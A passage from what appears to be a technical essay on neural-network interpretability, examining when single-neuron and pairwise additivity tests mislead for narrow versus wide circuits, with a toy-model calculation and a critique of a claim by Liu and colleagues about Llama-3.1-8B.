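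### Is a narrow circuit necessary or sufficient?

The effects of neurons in a narrow circuit do not always add up. The AND and OR networks each have only two inputs and an ε of 1, and ε would stay at 1 if idle neurons were added around them.

If a thousand last-layer neurons each write a little along the direction d, and together they barely change the length of the residual stream, their effects on F are almost exactly additive. This holds even if each effect is below the noise floor, although testing one neuron at a time couldn't then verify it.

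Testing pairs can also mislead in wide circuits, because many small pairwise interactions can add up. In the earlier toy model, F is the square of a signal that identical neurons share equally. With a thousand neurons, ε for any pair is 0.0005, so every pair would pass a test of additivity. But the single effects sum to 2, while removing the whole circuit lowers F by 1, so the sum would overestimate the circuit's effect by a factor of two.

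Liu and colleagues restrict single-neuron attribution to narrow circuits. This is also hard to reconcile with their statement just before it, about Llama-3.1-8B, that attribution is informative "precisely when the circuit is distributed enough for gradient methods to compete". Both statements could be partly right for a circuit that meets the earlier two-sided condition, narrow enough to measure but wide enough that no neuron dominates.
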